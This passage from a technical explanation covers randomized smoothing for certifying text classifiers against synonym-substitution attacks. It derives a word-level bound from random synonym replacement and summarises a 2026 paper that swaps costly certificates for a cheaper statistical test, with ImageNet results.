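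The heat equation still applies to noise added to the word vectors, but the radius is then a distance between vectors. Replacing one word with a synonym may change the word's vector by a large distance. To guarantee anything about word changes, we would have to know how far every allowed substitution moves the vectors. The accuracy figures above therefore measure resistance to three known attacks and are not certificates.

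Random word replacement gives a guarantee in terms of words. Suppose each word belongs to a fixed group of synonyms, and over a time t we independently replace each word, with probability 1 − e^(−t), by a random member of its group. The average score u satisfies

∂u/∂t = Σᵢ (Aᵢu − u),

where Aᵢu is the average of u over all choices for word i. As in the heated rod, the score at each text moves towards the average over its neighbours, which are now the texts that differ in one word.

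If an attacker swaps k words for synonyms, the randomized versions of the two texts have the same distribution whenever the noise replaces all k of those words. The score can therefore change by at most 1 − (1 − e^(−t))^k. With 90% of words replaced and k = 3, this bound is 0.27, so a leading score above 0.77 guarantees that the attack can't change the answer. With 50% replaced, the bound is 0.88, and no score is high enough to guarantee this. A useful guarantee against a few substitutions therefore requires a classifier that can classify text in which most words are random synonyms.

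Insertions and deletions also lack the symmetry of Gaussian noise, which is as likely to take x to y as y to x. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, note that if the attacker can insert words, the certificate has to cover every text that can be obtained by deleting words from the received one.

They are mainly concerned that smoothing takes too much computation for a large language model, since it may need about 2,000 model runs per input. They replace the certificate with a test that takes little computation, and guarantee that an attack both changes the prediction and passes the test on at most 5% of future inputs. In one version, they adjust the test on noisy copies of clean inputs and apply the probit bound to its overall error rate. For σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the error rate on those copies must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05)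 − 0.28), or 2.7%, for it to stay below 5% under attack.

On ImageNet at this radius, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of photographs with 2,000 runs each. With the shorter test, 56.1% passed after 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate only on photographs that did not pass the shorter test raised the total to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs. The 5% limit is an average over inputs like those used to adjust the test, so it does not hold against an attacker who can choose which photographs to submit.
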